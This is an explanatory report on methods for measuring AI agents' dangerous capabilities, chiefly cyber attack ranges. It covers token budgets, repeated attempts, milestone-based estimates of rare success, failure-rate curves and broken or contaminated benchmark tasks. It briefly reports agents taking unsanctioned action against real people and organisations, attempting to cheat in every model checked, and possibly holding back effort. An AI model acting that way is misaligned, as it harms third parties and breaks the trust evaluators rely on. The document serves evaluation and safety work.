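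If the token budget for each attempt is below the minimum a task requires, a model won't complete the task however many attempts it gets. No model that AISI tested completed the corporate range with a budget under 30 million tokens. Even the model that completed six out of ten runs with 100 million tokens each would therefore probably have completed none with 10 million each.

The benefit varies a lot between tasks. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models with far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. One of their benchmarks was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields. The last column below is calculated from the others, to allow for how much each budget grew:

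| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6.3 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 9.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1.0 point |

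Terminal-Bench scores rose almost as much per tenfold increase in budget as FrontierMath scores did. Their total gain looks small because the budget grew by only about a third. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, scores barely moved even when the budget grew more than 600-fold.

McFadyen and colleagues also give a test for whether a budget was large enough. They calculate a slope by subtracting the score at half the budget from the score at the full budget, then dividing by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30. If a score rises from 50% to 52% over the second half of the budget, the slope is 6.6 percentage points per tenfold increase in budget. They count a slope below 1 point as a plateau.

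On the corporate range, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, apparently because it couldn't get any further, while the newer Mythos Preview had levelled off near the top. A plateau is therefore hard to interpret without the score at which it occurs. It also applies only to the setup tested, because the agent might improve further with a better scaffold.

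### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator can spend a fixed number of tokens on one long run or divide them among several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run with ten runs of a tenth the length, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the tokens raised the score from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, the score rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs.

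Splitting the token budget across multiple runs began to help at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath. Evaluators of long tasks should therefore make each run long enough before using any remaining tokens for more runs.

Counting a task as passed if any of ten attempts succeeds also helps to separate weak agents but makes strong ones look alike. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds on 1% of attempts passes about 10% of tasks, one that succeeds on 10% passes about 65%, and one that succeeds on half passes about 99.9%. The rule suits a threat in which an attacker can quietly try again, but not one in which the first failure alerts the defenders. Reporting the success rate per attempt lets readers work out either case.

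The number of attempts can vary by task. *Knowing When to Stop*, a paper on adaptive evaluation, proposes repeating a task only until the estimate is precise or stable enough. In an evaluation of 200 items with ten planned attempts each, this cut the number of attempts by 57% to 97%. The method is more cautious about stopping with weak models, for which rare successes matter most. That caution is essential when testing for dangerous capabilities, because a simpler rule might stop after a few identical failures, when a score of zero is least informative. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduced a free tool that uses the same approach.

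### Tools and feedback

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so long runs need a scaffold that keeps the text within that limit. McFadyen and colleagues replaced the earlier part of a run with a summary whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens. Without a step like this, an agent may fail a long task because the text exceeds the limit, however large its budget.

Agents should have the same tools as the attacker in the threat model. In a 122-run comparison of two ranges, AISI gave agents internet access, as a capable human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' safety filters. These choices keep scores from being artificially low, but they make the test more dangerous. In that exercise, agents took what AISI called sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. More tools also give agents more ways to cheat. AISI has found attempted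 cheating in every model it has checked for it, so someone has to check how an agent reached a milestone before counting it.

When an agent can submit more than one answer, feedback on those answers can greatly affect its score. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was correct, but 9.3 when they didn't. An attacker often gets this feedback, because an attack on a computer visibly works or fails. On questions that don't provide such feedback, telling the agent that it was wrong gives it help it wouldn't normally have.

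Scores also depend on which submissions count. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission was correct, even if the agent later replaced it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench.

### A cap that keeps agents apart

AISI needs its cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt to calculate time horizons on its shorter cyber tasks. Without the cap, scores are too close to the maximum to show differences between agents. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks in every attempt with the cap, and all six in every attempt without it.

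But a capped test measures what an agent can do on a small budget, which may be much less than what it can do with more. At the price of the range runs above, 2.5 million tokens cost about $2, and few attackers would give up after spending that. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes earlier tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, in which runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. About 8% of the tasks were solvable only with more than 10 million tokens.

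AISI estimates that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the best models' 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, a difference large enough to affect a decision about a threshold. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task takes 12 hours. AISI's curve-fitting method also penalizes extreme values, which probably has a strong influence on the estimate when agents solve almost every task.

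The cap also affects how fast progress appears to be. Among models released over the past year, horizons grew about 60% faster under the higher cap. At that ratio, horizons that double every five months under the lower cap would double about every three months under the higher one.

The cap can still be worth using because it keeps models comparable and each attempt cheap. But the comparison can mislead if some agents benefit more than others from extra tokens. Suppose agent A scores 40% with the cap and 45% without it, while agent B scores 30% and 70%. The capped test would rank A first, even though B is more dangerous. AISI found that newer models tend to gain more from larger budgets, so this kind of misranking could easily happen.

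A capped score is therefore reasonable evidence about a trend, but not evidence that an agent is below a danger threshold. An agent that reaches the threshold despite the cap has still crossed it. If agents' scores differ only when a cap is applied, the evaluator needs harder tasks. AISI is building ranges with active defences, which should lower scores for a reason that also exists in real networks.

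### What to report

The most informative result is a curve of the score against the budget, along with the number of attempts, the tools and the rules for feedback and help. If the evaluator needs a single number, the best choice depends on the shape of the curve:

- If the score levels off early, report the score at the plateau.
- If it is still rising at the largest budget, report that score as a lower bound, along with the slope.
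- If agents can already reach the goal, report the smallest budget that reaches it at a chosen success rate. This number can keep falling after the success rate has hit the ceiling.

Irregular, a company that worked with AISI on the 2026 tests, proposed another measure, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose 20 attempts cost $100 in total with a low budget and produce one success, $200 with a medium budget and produce four, and $500 with a high budget and produce five. The cost per success is then $100, $50 and $100, respectively. AISI suggests looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success to avoid paying for unproductive tokens. This minimum is a sensible estimate of what an economical attacker would spend, but the high budget still produced an extra success, which could be the only solution to the hardest task.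 The measure is also undefined when there are no successes.

Models can compare differently at equal token budgets than at equal spending. At the prices AISI used, a 100-million-token run on the corporate range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One Opus run therefore cost as much as about 70 DeepSeek runs. DeepSeek's average run didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5's, and the extra runs don't help if they all stall at the same step. But if the stalls are partly bad luck, an attacker with $85 has many more chances to succeed with DeepSeek than a comparison at equal tokens suggests.

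## Estimating success on the whole goal from its parts

For a dangerous capability, the agent's chance of achieving the whole goal matters most. Scores on milestones and component tasks don't directly give that chance, so an evaluator has to estimate it from them when end-to-end runs almost always fail. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two methods for this in 2024, and Højmark and colleagues tested both later that year. The first method multiplies the success rates of successive milestones. In the second, a human expert helps the agent through the task, and the evaluator discounts the result to account for the help.

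### Multiplying milestone rates

Suppose a task has n milestones and the agent can only finish by passing all of them in order. The chance of success is then

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁),

where P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance that a run passes milestone 2 given that it has passed milestone 1. The formula doesn't need the steps to be independent, because each rate already allows for what happened before it. To estimate the rates, the evaluator runs the agent many times up to milestone 1, starts a new batch of runs from the point where milestone 1 is complete, and continues in the same way to the end.

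If the three milestones of a task have rates of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the chance of completing the task is 0.001. With 100 runs per milestone, the errors are as follows:

| Milestone | Rate (p) | Expected passes in 100 runs | Relative variance, (1 − p)/(100p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.19 |

When independent estimates are multiplied, their relative variances roughly add. The total here is 0.32, and its square root gives a relative error of about 57%, so the evaluator would know the success rate to within a factor of about three. If the evaluator instead used the 300 runs for end-to-end attempts, the relative error would be about 180%, with a 74% chance of seeing no successes. Matching the milestone method's precision would take about 3,100 end-to-end runs.

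Højmark and colleagues prove that N runs at each milestone never give a larger variance than N end-to-end runs. The milestone method uses several times as many runs in this comparison, but each covers only part of the task, so the total cost may be similar. The benefit is small when the task is easy. For two milestones with success rates of 50% each, the relative variance is 2/N, compared with 3/N for end-to-end runs. For the three milestones above, it is 32/N, compared with 999/N.

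The method also gives a tighter upper bound on the success rate when the agent never completes the whole task. If none of 100 runs passed milestone 3, the pass rate for that milestone could be at most about 3%. Multiplying by the pass rates for the other two milestones would put the success rate on the whole task at 0.06% or less, ignoring the uncertainty in those two rates. By comparison, 300 failed end-to-end runs would only show that the success rate is below about 1%.

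### Routes the milestones leave out

The formula counts only the runs that pass the chosen milestones in the chosen order. Suppose it gives an estimate of 0.001, but the agent can also finish the task by a second route that adds 0.004 to its chance of success. The true chance is then about 0.005, five times the estimate. More runs wouldn't correct this. With 10,000 runs per milestone, the relative sampling error would fall to about 6%, and the evaluator would confidently report 0.001.

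End-to-end runs include every route to the goal, so they are a useful check on the milestone estimate. If the true success rate were 0.001, the chance of two or more successes in 300 runs would be less than 4%. At 0.005, it would be 44%. Two or more successes would be a good reason to doubt the milestone estimate, although fewer wouldn't confirm it.

The milestone method measures one route through an AND/OR tree. If an evaluator knows of several, how to combine them depends on who chooses the route and whether the agent can try more than one. If the agent picks one route per run, the overall success rate is the chance of picking each route times the chance of success on it, summed over all routes. The second route above could add 0.004 because the agent tries it in one run out of ten and then succeeds 4% of the time. But someone misusing the agent could tell it to take that route every time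 and succeed in 4% of runs, eight times the agent's overall rate.

An agent that can try two routes in the same run, each with a 30% chance of success, has a 51% chance overall if the routes fail independently. The overall chance is still 30% if the same obstacle blocks both routes, and it may be close to 30% if failing on the first route alerts the defenders.

### A test on ten small tasks

Højmark and colleagues compared milestone estimates with end-to-end results on ten computer tasks, each with two to eight milestones. They describe the tasks as mainly from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, though their appendix marks only four as adapted from it. In one task, the agent must solve a puzzle in each text file to find the next. GPT-4o attempted six of the tasks and GPT-3.5 Turbo the other four, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

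For each task, they ran the agent 100 times from start to finish and 100 times at each milestone. They then graded the end-to-end runs in two ways. The first required a correct answer at every milestone, in order, as the formula assumes. With this grading, the end-to-end rate fell within the milestone estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on nine of the ten tasks. The second looked only at the final answer, and the end-to-end rate was then above the interval on seven of the ten. Six of the tasks show the range of results:

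| Task | Milestone estimate | End to end, all milestones required | End to end, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a program, run it and edit it again | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| Follow a trail of puzzles | 39% | 46% | 79% |
| Calculate volumes of freon | 56% | 58% | 91% |
| Work out who gave no gift | 32% | 38% | 48% |
| Debug a program and use its output | 36% | 30% | 40% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 95% | 96% | 96% |

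On a typical task, the true rate was about 1.3 times the milestone estimate, but on the program-editing task it was 30 times as high. Even at 0.3%, the top of the interval for that task, three successes in 100 runs would happen less than 1% of the time, so this error is probably not just noise. The mismatch under the stricter grading is weaker evidence because it comes from a single success.

The program-editing task was also the only one where the agent rarely succeeded, and the method is meant for tasks where success is rare. Good calibration on the other tasks is weak evidence about goals that an agent achieves once in 1,000 runs. There seems to be no similar test on agents from 2025 or 2026. The bias could well be larger for them, since more capable agents are likely to find more ways around a fixed list of milestones. Højmark and colleagues also expect the bias to grow with task complexity.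 In a large codebase, for example, an agent could reasonably fix several bugs in any order.

### Starting from a correct state

To estimate the success rate at milestone 2, the evaluator needs a state in which milestone 1 is complete. Phuong and colleagues used a solution written by a person. Højmark and colleagues picked at random from the agent's own runs that had passed milestone 1.

The two choices can give quite different rates. Suppose half of the agent's runs that pass milestone 1 leave tidy files and the other half leave messy ones. The agent then passes milestone 2 in 40% of runs that start from tidy files and 10% of runs that start from messy files. The correct rate for the formula is the average, 25%. A human solution replaces this mixture with a single starting state. If that state resembles the tidy files, the measured rate will be about 40%, which is too high. If the agent has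 trouble following someone else's method, the rate could be too low. Starting from a human solution may also leave the agent with time or money that it would otherwise have used by then.

The effect can be large, as in the program-editing task. When the researchers reran its second milestone from a human-written solution, the estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%, higher than the end-to-end rate under either grading. A correct start can therefore raise the estimate while missing routes lower it, and a milestone estimate may be close to the true rate only because the two errors cancel.

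Starting from the agent's own runs avoids the mismatch but requires enough of them. Only seven of the 100 runs passed the first milestone of the program-editing task, so all 100 runs at the second milestone started from those seven. In the example with tidy and messy files, using only seven starting points would add an error of about 6 percentage points to the second rate, more than the 4 points from having only 100 runs. A confidence interval that treats the 100 runs as independent would be too narrow.

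If no run passes a milestone, runs at later milestones have to start from a human-written state, and their success rates estimate only the chance of finishing from that state. Multiplying the rates for all the milestones would give an overall estimate that is either zero or dependent on the rate assumed for the milestone that no run passed.

### Discounting an expert's help

Phuong and colleagues' second method, expert best-of-N, is for tasks on which the agent can't make progress by itself. As Højmark and colleagues describe it, the evaluator does the following at every step:

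1. Sample N possible next messages from the model.
2. Sort them from the most to the least probable according to the model.
3. Have an expert go down the list and choose the first one that seems to make progress. Call its position i.
4. Multiply the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)).

The infinite series of weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on adds up to 1, so the weights can serve as a probability distribution over positions. Specifying position i under this distribution takes log₂(i(i + 1)) bits, and the method uses this number to measure how much the expert contributed. If the expert chooses positions 1, 1, 3 and 2 in a four-step task, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6, or about 0.35%.

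The weight is too low when most of the messages would work. Even if all of them would, the expert chooses the first and the estimate still halves. Ten trivial steps would therefore reduce the estimate by a factor of about 1,000. If a message's position on the list has nothing to do with whether it helps, the average weight can be compared with the rate it should represent:

| Share of messages that make progress | Average weight |
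|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 10% | 8% |

The weight is roughly right for hard steps, but a long task usually has many easy steps, and the errors in their weights multiply. With ten steps that each have a 50% chance of success, the estimate would be too low by a factor of about 130.

The method did badly on the ten test tasks, where Højmark and colleagues sampled 16 messages per step and did three runs per task. The agent calculated the freon volumes correctly 91% of the time, but the method's estimate was 0.2%. On the doubling task, which has eight milestones, the method estimated 0.4% when the true rate was 96%. The 0.4% is almost exactly (1/2)^8, as if the expert had accepted the first message at each step. Adding easy steps lowers the estimate without making the task harder, so an easy task and a hard one can get the same estimate. No later adjustment can therefore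 turn the estimate into a reliable probability.

Another method had the expert count how many of the sampled messages made progress and used that share as the rate for the step. This raised the freon estimate to 24%, much closer but still far too low. The expert's choices can show where an agent gets stuck and what it can do with help, but they shouldn't supply the probability used in a safety decision.

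### Copying promising runs

The milestone method resembles subset simulation, which engineers use to estimate the chance of rare failures. Both express a rare event as a series of more likely ones. But subset simulation produces new examples at each level by randomly changing the ones that reached it, in a way that preserves their natural probabilities.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a related method called adaptive multilevel splitting, which sets the levels from the results. For example, an evaluator could score 1,000 samples by how close each is to the event, keep the best 100 and copy them until there are 1,000 again. The evaluator then randomly changes the copies without letting them fall below the level, and repeats the process. If a tenth of the samples in each round reach the next level, the estimate after three levels is 0.1 × 0.1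 × 0.1, or 0.001. Applying this to agents would be difficult, because it isn't clear how to make a small change to an hours-long run while preserving its natural probability.

Weighted ensemble sampling, which Højmark and colleagues suggested as a promising alternative, doesn't need such changes. It copies a run partway through and lets the copies continue differently by chance. Suppose 100 runs start with a weight of 0.01 each. At a checkpoint, 5 of them have access to a second machine and 95 don't. The evaluator now wants 50 runs in each group:

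- The group with access has a total weight of 0.05. The evaluator copies these runs until there are 50, each with a weight of 0.001.
- The group without access has a total weight of 0.95. The evaluator keeps a random 50, each with a weight of 0.019.

All 100 runs then continue, and the estimate is the total weight of those that succeed. If two runs with access succeed, the estimate is 0.002. If one run without access also succeeds, by an unexpected route, the estimate rises to 0.021. The milestone method would have missed that success because it does not count runs that skip a milestone.

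*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) proves that the estimate is unbiased however the evaluator groups the runs. A poor choice of checkpoint therefore makes the estimate noisier but not wrong on average. The noise can be considerable, as the jump from 0.002 to 0.021 shows. If successes without access are rare, most evaluations will miss them, and their estimates will be too low.

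Liu and colleagues use the method to estimate how often a language model produces unwanted text, such as a toxic story. Their "runs" are partly written responses, and they use the model's internal representations to judge which are promising. They report that this gives more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling. Dorman and Gillman (2026) describe this area of research as still in its infancy in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. There seems to be no published test of the method on agents that use tools. The evaluator would have to copy such an agent's whole virtual machine at each checkpoint, which is feasible in a simulated network but not when the agent is using outside accounts or services.

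### Extrapolating from repeated attempts

If the agent occasionally succeeds at a task, an evaluator can predict how it would do with more attempts. With a success rate of p, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Estimating p requires some successes, so when the agent has none, evaluators may try to use successes from similar tasks.

The average success rate over such a set isn't enough to predict how many tasks the agent will solve with repeated attempts. For example, two sets of 100 tasks could each have an average success rate of 1%. In the first, the agent has a 1% chance on every task. In the second, it always solves one task and never solves the others. With 100 attempts per task, the agent would solve about 63 tasks in the first set but only one in the second. The evaluator therefore has to estimate how success rates vary across tasks, and tasks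 with only failures contribute little to that estimate.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, checked the formula on synthetic algebra problems and found that it matched the measured results very closely. They estimated each problem's success rate from 128 answers, so the match supports the formula within that range but doesn't show that 128 answers can predict the results of 10,000 attempts.

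### A constant chance of failure

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a way to estimate success on a long task from results on shorter ones. The model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human completion time. If h is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of success on a task of length t is

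P(success) = 2^(−t/h).

Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, as it would if the task were a chain of independent steps and failing any step meant failing the task. But evaluators don't need to identify the steps to use the model.

Evaluators can also test the model, because it predicts that the 80% horizon is log(0.8)/log(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon was typically 4 to 6 times the 80% horizon, which gives ratios of 0.17 to 0.25, all below the predicted 0.32.

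The gap was larger for Claude Opus 4.5. METR originally measured its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. A constant failure rate would have put the 80% horizon at about 93 minutes. METR's curve-fitting penalty at the time tended to exaggerate such gaps, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.6 had a ratio of about 0.10 even after METR removed the penalty.

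Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which adds a shape parameter k:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

The failure rate is constant when the Weibull curve's shape parameter, k, is 1, and looks as if it falls during a task when k is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. The Weibull curve fitted about as well as METR's logistic curve, and each fitted better for seven models.

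In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up the constant hazard rate because of these results. He was still puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5's unusually low ratio, since its estimated shape parameter, k, was similar to that of other agents. A ratio of 0.09 would require a k of about 0.48.

The choice of curve matters a lot for a goal well beyond the agent's horizon. The table compares three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours. The last two curves also have the same 80% horizon:

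| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 20-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 39 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 0.1% |
| Weibull with k = 0.6 | 18 minutes | 6 seconds | 6% |
| Logistic | 18 minutes | 14 seconds | 16% |

Using a constant rate could make an agent look 60 to 160 times less likely to achieve the long goal than the other curves suggest, so it is unsuitable for an evaluator who needs a cautious estimate. The choice between the Weibull and logistic curves is much less clear. Hamilton notes that they nearly agree in the middle of the range, where most of the data are, and diverge at the extremes.

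### What the average curve hides

A curve can have k below 1 even if agents don't become more reliable as they work through a task. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on each task, with a half-life of 10 minutes on half of the tasks and 10 hours on the other half. It would average 47% success on one-hour tasks and 25% on ten-hour tasks. A single constant rate fitted to the one-hour result would predict less than 0.1% on the ten-hour tasks. The average falls more slowly than that because nearly all the successes on long tasks are on the easier kind.

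Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem is general. A mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can produce any Weibull curve with k of 1 or less and any logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less. Fitting the curve better can't solve this, but running the same task repeatedly can help.

If an agent's failure rate stays constant throughout a task, it is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at an equivalent two-hour task. This also holds on average across tasks of varying difficulty, provided the mix of difficulty is the same at each length. If agents succeed twice at one-hour tasks more often than they succeed once at two-hour tasks, failures become more likely as a task continues, or difficulty grows faster than the time humans need.

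Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's data and found no evidence of a declining failure rate. In the older data, the rate appeared to rise for all five leading models. In the newer data, three of the five models that Zhao could test with runs from separate batches showed the same pattern, but none of ten did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The test assumes that a short task behaves like the beginning of a longer one, which METR's data can't confirm because no one has run the same task at several lengths.

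Zhao cites another analysis of the data, which looked at the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four runs. The ordinary 50% horizon was only about 2.4 times as long as this, whereas constant failure rates would have made it four times as long. Agents are therefore more consistent on a given task than the constant-rate model predicts.

A low predicted success rate on the curve is ambiguous, which matters when the goal is dangerous. A rate of 6% could mean that the agent has a 6% chance in every run, so someone who can try 50 times would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. It could also mean that the agent reliably achieves 6% of goals of that length and never achieves the rest, in which case more attempts wouldn't help. The curve can't show which of these is closer to the truth for a particular goal. Repeated runs on tasks that closely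 resemble the goal would give better evidence.

### When the whole goes worse than the parts predict

An estimate from parts is too low when it leaves out routes to the goal. But agents can do worse on a whole task than their results on the parts suggest, which makes the estimate too high. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured this shortfall with simulated building blocks.

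In one task, the model had three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm tall, and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure the blocks as often as it wanted, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. The error for an 8 cm block was therefore about 0.8 cm after one measurement and 0.2 cm after averaging 16.

The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of a block and recorded its errors. They then simulated the whole task 10,000 times, adding errors of that size to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that seemed tallest. This predicted how tall the tower would be if the model measured as carefully during the whole task as it had in the separate one. They compared the prediction with the model's actual towers using

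goal-directedness = (actual − random)/(predicted − random),

where "random" is the average height from choosing blocks at random. If random towers average 15 cm, the prediction is 18 cm and the model's towers average 17 cm, the score is 2/3. A score of 1 means that the parts predicted the whole correctly.

Most of the eight models, all from early 2025 or before, scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it moved on after measuring each one once. The length of the text didn't explain the drop in performance.

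The shortfall depended on the task. Everitt and colleagues also asked the models to plan and build two towers of similar height while the environment sometimes changed their actions or added distracting text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as their results on the separate parts predicted. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement but no better than the other models at the full task. A single correction factor for all tasks would therefore be unreliable.

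The experiments are small and simple compared with a real attack, and they leave out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's responses. Newer agents may not take the same shortcuts. Still, the results show a risk in multiplying the success rates of stand-alone component tasks. The milestone method is less exposed to this error when it continues the agent's own runs with the original instructions, because the agent is still working on the whole task when the evaluator measures each rate.

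A high correlation between estimated and actual success rates doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate either. In the algebra experiments, Wang and colleagues compared the model's success rate on multi-step problems with the product of its success rates on the individual steps when given the correct intermediate results. The correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.96. But a product that was always twice the true rate would also have a correlation of 1 with it, so the product can rank problems well but may not give the right probability.

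For safety decisions, an evaluator shouldn't lower an estimate just because today's agent puts less effort into the whole task. In one experiment, Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", which improved its towers but left them well short of the prediction. Better instructions, tools or training might close more of the gap without improving any component skill.

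## Checking that the measured difficulty is real

A high difficulty rating can mean that a task is hard or that it is broken. A low score can mean that the agent lacks the ability, that the setup interfered, or that the agent held back. Before relying on the ratings, an evaluator should check the tasks, then the successes, then the failures.

### Impossible tasks that look hard

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of 500 software bugs, in 2024 by having three engineers review each candidate problem to filter out unfair ones. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the problems were responsible for the slow progress.

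At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. One description covered a single bug, but the tests covered three that the original developer had fixed together.

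A working reference solution doesn't rule out such faults. Every SWE-bench problem comes with the original developer's fix, which passes the tests, but the tests may reject every other correct solution. A stronger check is to have a second person solve the task from the instructions alone. Very different agents all failing with the same error is also a warning sign.

After the first audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents with access to each task's code then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher judged 200 of them broken. Engineers who reviewed the same flagged tasks found 249 broken.

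The best model scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, failing about 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers considered broken. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 with other faults, perhaps by guessing or remembering what the tests required. An audit that covers only failed tasks, as the first one did, will miss lax tests.

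### Why faults gather at the top

As agents improve, they solve the sound tasks and leave the impossible ones behind. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 500 tasks are impossible:

| Share of sound tasks the agent solves | Score | Sound tasks failed | Impossible tasks failed | Impossible share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 225 | 50 | 18% |
| 90% | 81% | 45 | 50 | 53% |
| 98% | 88% | 9 | 50 | 85% |

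As the agent improves, the number of impossible tasks stays the same, but they come to make up most of the tasks it still fails. If the evaluator rates difficulty from results, all 50 impossible tasks end up in the hardest stratum. Progress then seems to stall just below 90%, and the agent seems far from solving anything harder. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, this error makes the agent look safer than it is.

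Faults don't cluster in the same way when experts assign the difficulty levels in advance. Because of errors, Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems (43%) in FrontierMath's three easier tiers and 19 of the 50 (38%) in Tier 4, or 42% overall. In May 2026, a month before the corrected version appeared, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*.

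The pattern of results can also help find wrong answer keys. Stronger models do better on a sound question, but they may do worse if the key is wrong, because they more often give the true answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses results from many models to rank suspect questions for human review. Maintainers can repeat the analysis whenever results from stronger models arrive, without rerunning the older models. The analysis can't help with a task that every model fails, because strong and weak models then get the same result.

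### Familiar tasks that look easy

A model's training data may have included a task or its solution, which is known as contamination. This makes the task look easier, and the model more capable, than they really are. OpenAI first noticed this on SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's auditors considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter that the task description didn't specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, information that could only have come from outside the task.

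OpenAI then tested for contamination more systematically. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, reference solution and tests, and allowed it up to 15 turns to get another model to reveal details that GPT-5 hadn't supplied. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did this when given only the task's ID number.

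A model that recites a task's solution has clearly seen it, but models may also benefit from solutions they have seen and can't recite. METR advises evaluators to collect specific evidence before excluding a high-scoring task. It suggests looking for long verbatim quotations and for agents that immediately write a working solution to a task that normally takes several rounds of debugging. Evaluators can also build new tasks of the same kind, as OpenAI did for ExploitBench, and check whether scores drop, though a drop may also mean that the new tasks are harder.

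*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) offers some reassurance to people choosing between models, but an evaluator comparing one model with a danger threshold needs the score itself to be accurate.

### Comparing predicted and observed difficulty

If an evaluator has predicted each task's difficulty from its description, the prediction errors can point to both broken and familiar tasks. Krsteski and Meyer calculate a residual for each task:

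residual = observed difficulty − predicted difficulty.

Both difficulties are in standard deviations from the benchmark's average. A task with a large positive residual was unexpectedly hard for agents and may be broken, while one with a large negative residual was unexpectedly easy and may be familiar to them or have a shortcut.

They tried this on two Django tasks from OpenAI's audit, both with a predicted difficulty of 0.05. The task with the missing parameter had an observed difficulty of 1.46, so its residual was +1.41. The task whose solution GPT-5.2 could recite had an observed difficulty of −0.51, so its residual was −0.56. Both residuals have the expected sign.

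However, these are only two cases, and both were already known to be suspect. The predictions are also weak, so the residuals vary almost as much as the difficulties themselves, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.92. If they follow a bell curve, about 30 tasks in a benchmark of 500 would have a residual of +1.41 or more, and about 135 would have one of −0.56 or less. A residual of +1.41 is therefore unusual enough to justify a closer look, but one of −0.56 is unremarkable. Residuals can help decide which tasks to review first, but they aren't reliable enough to justify excluding one.

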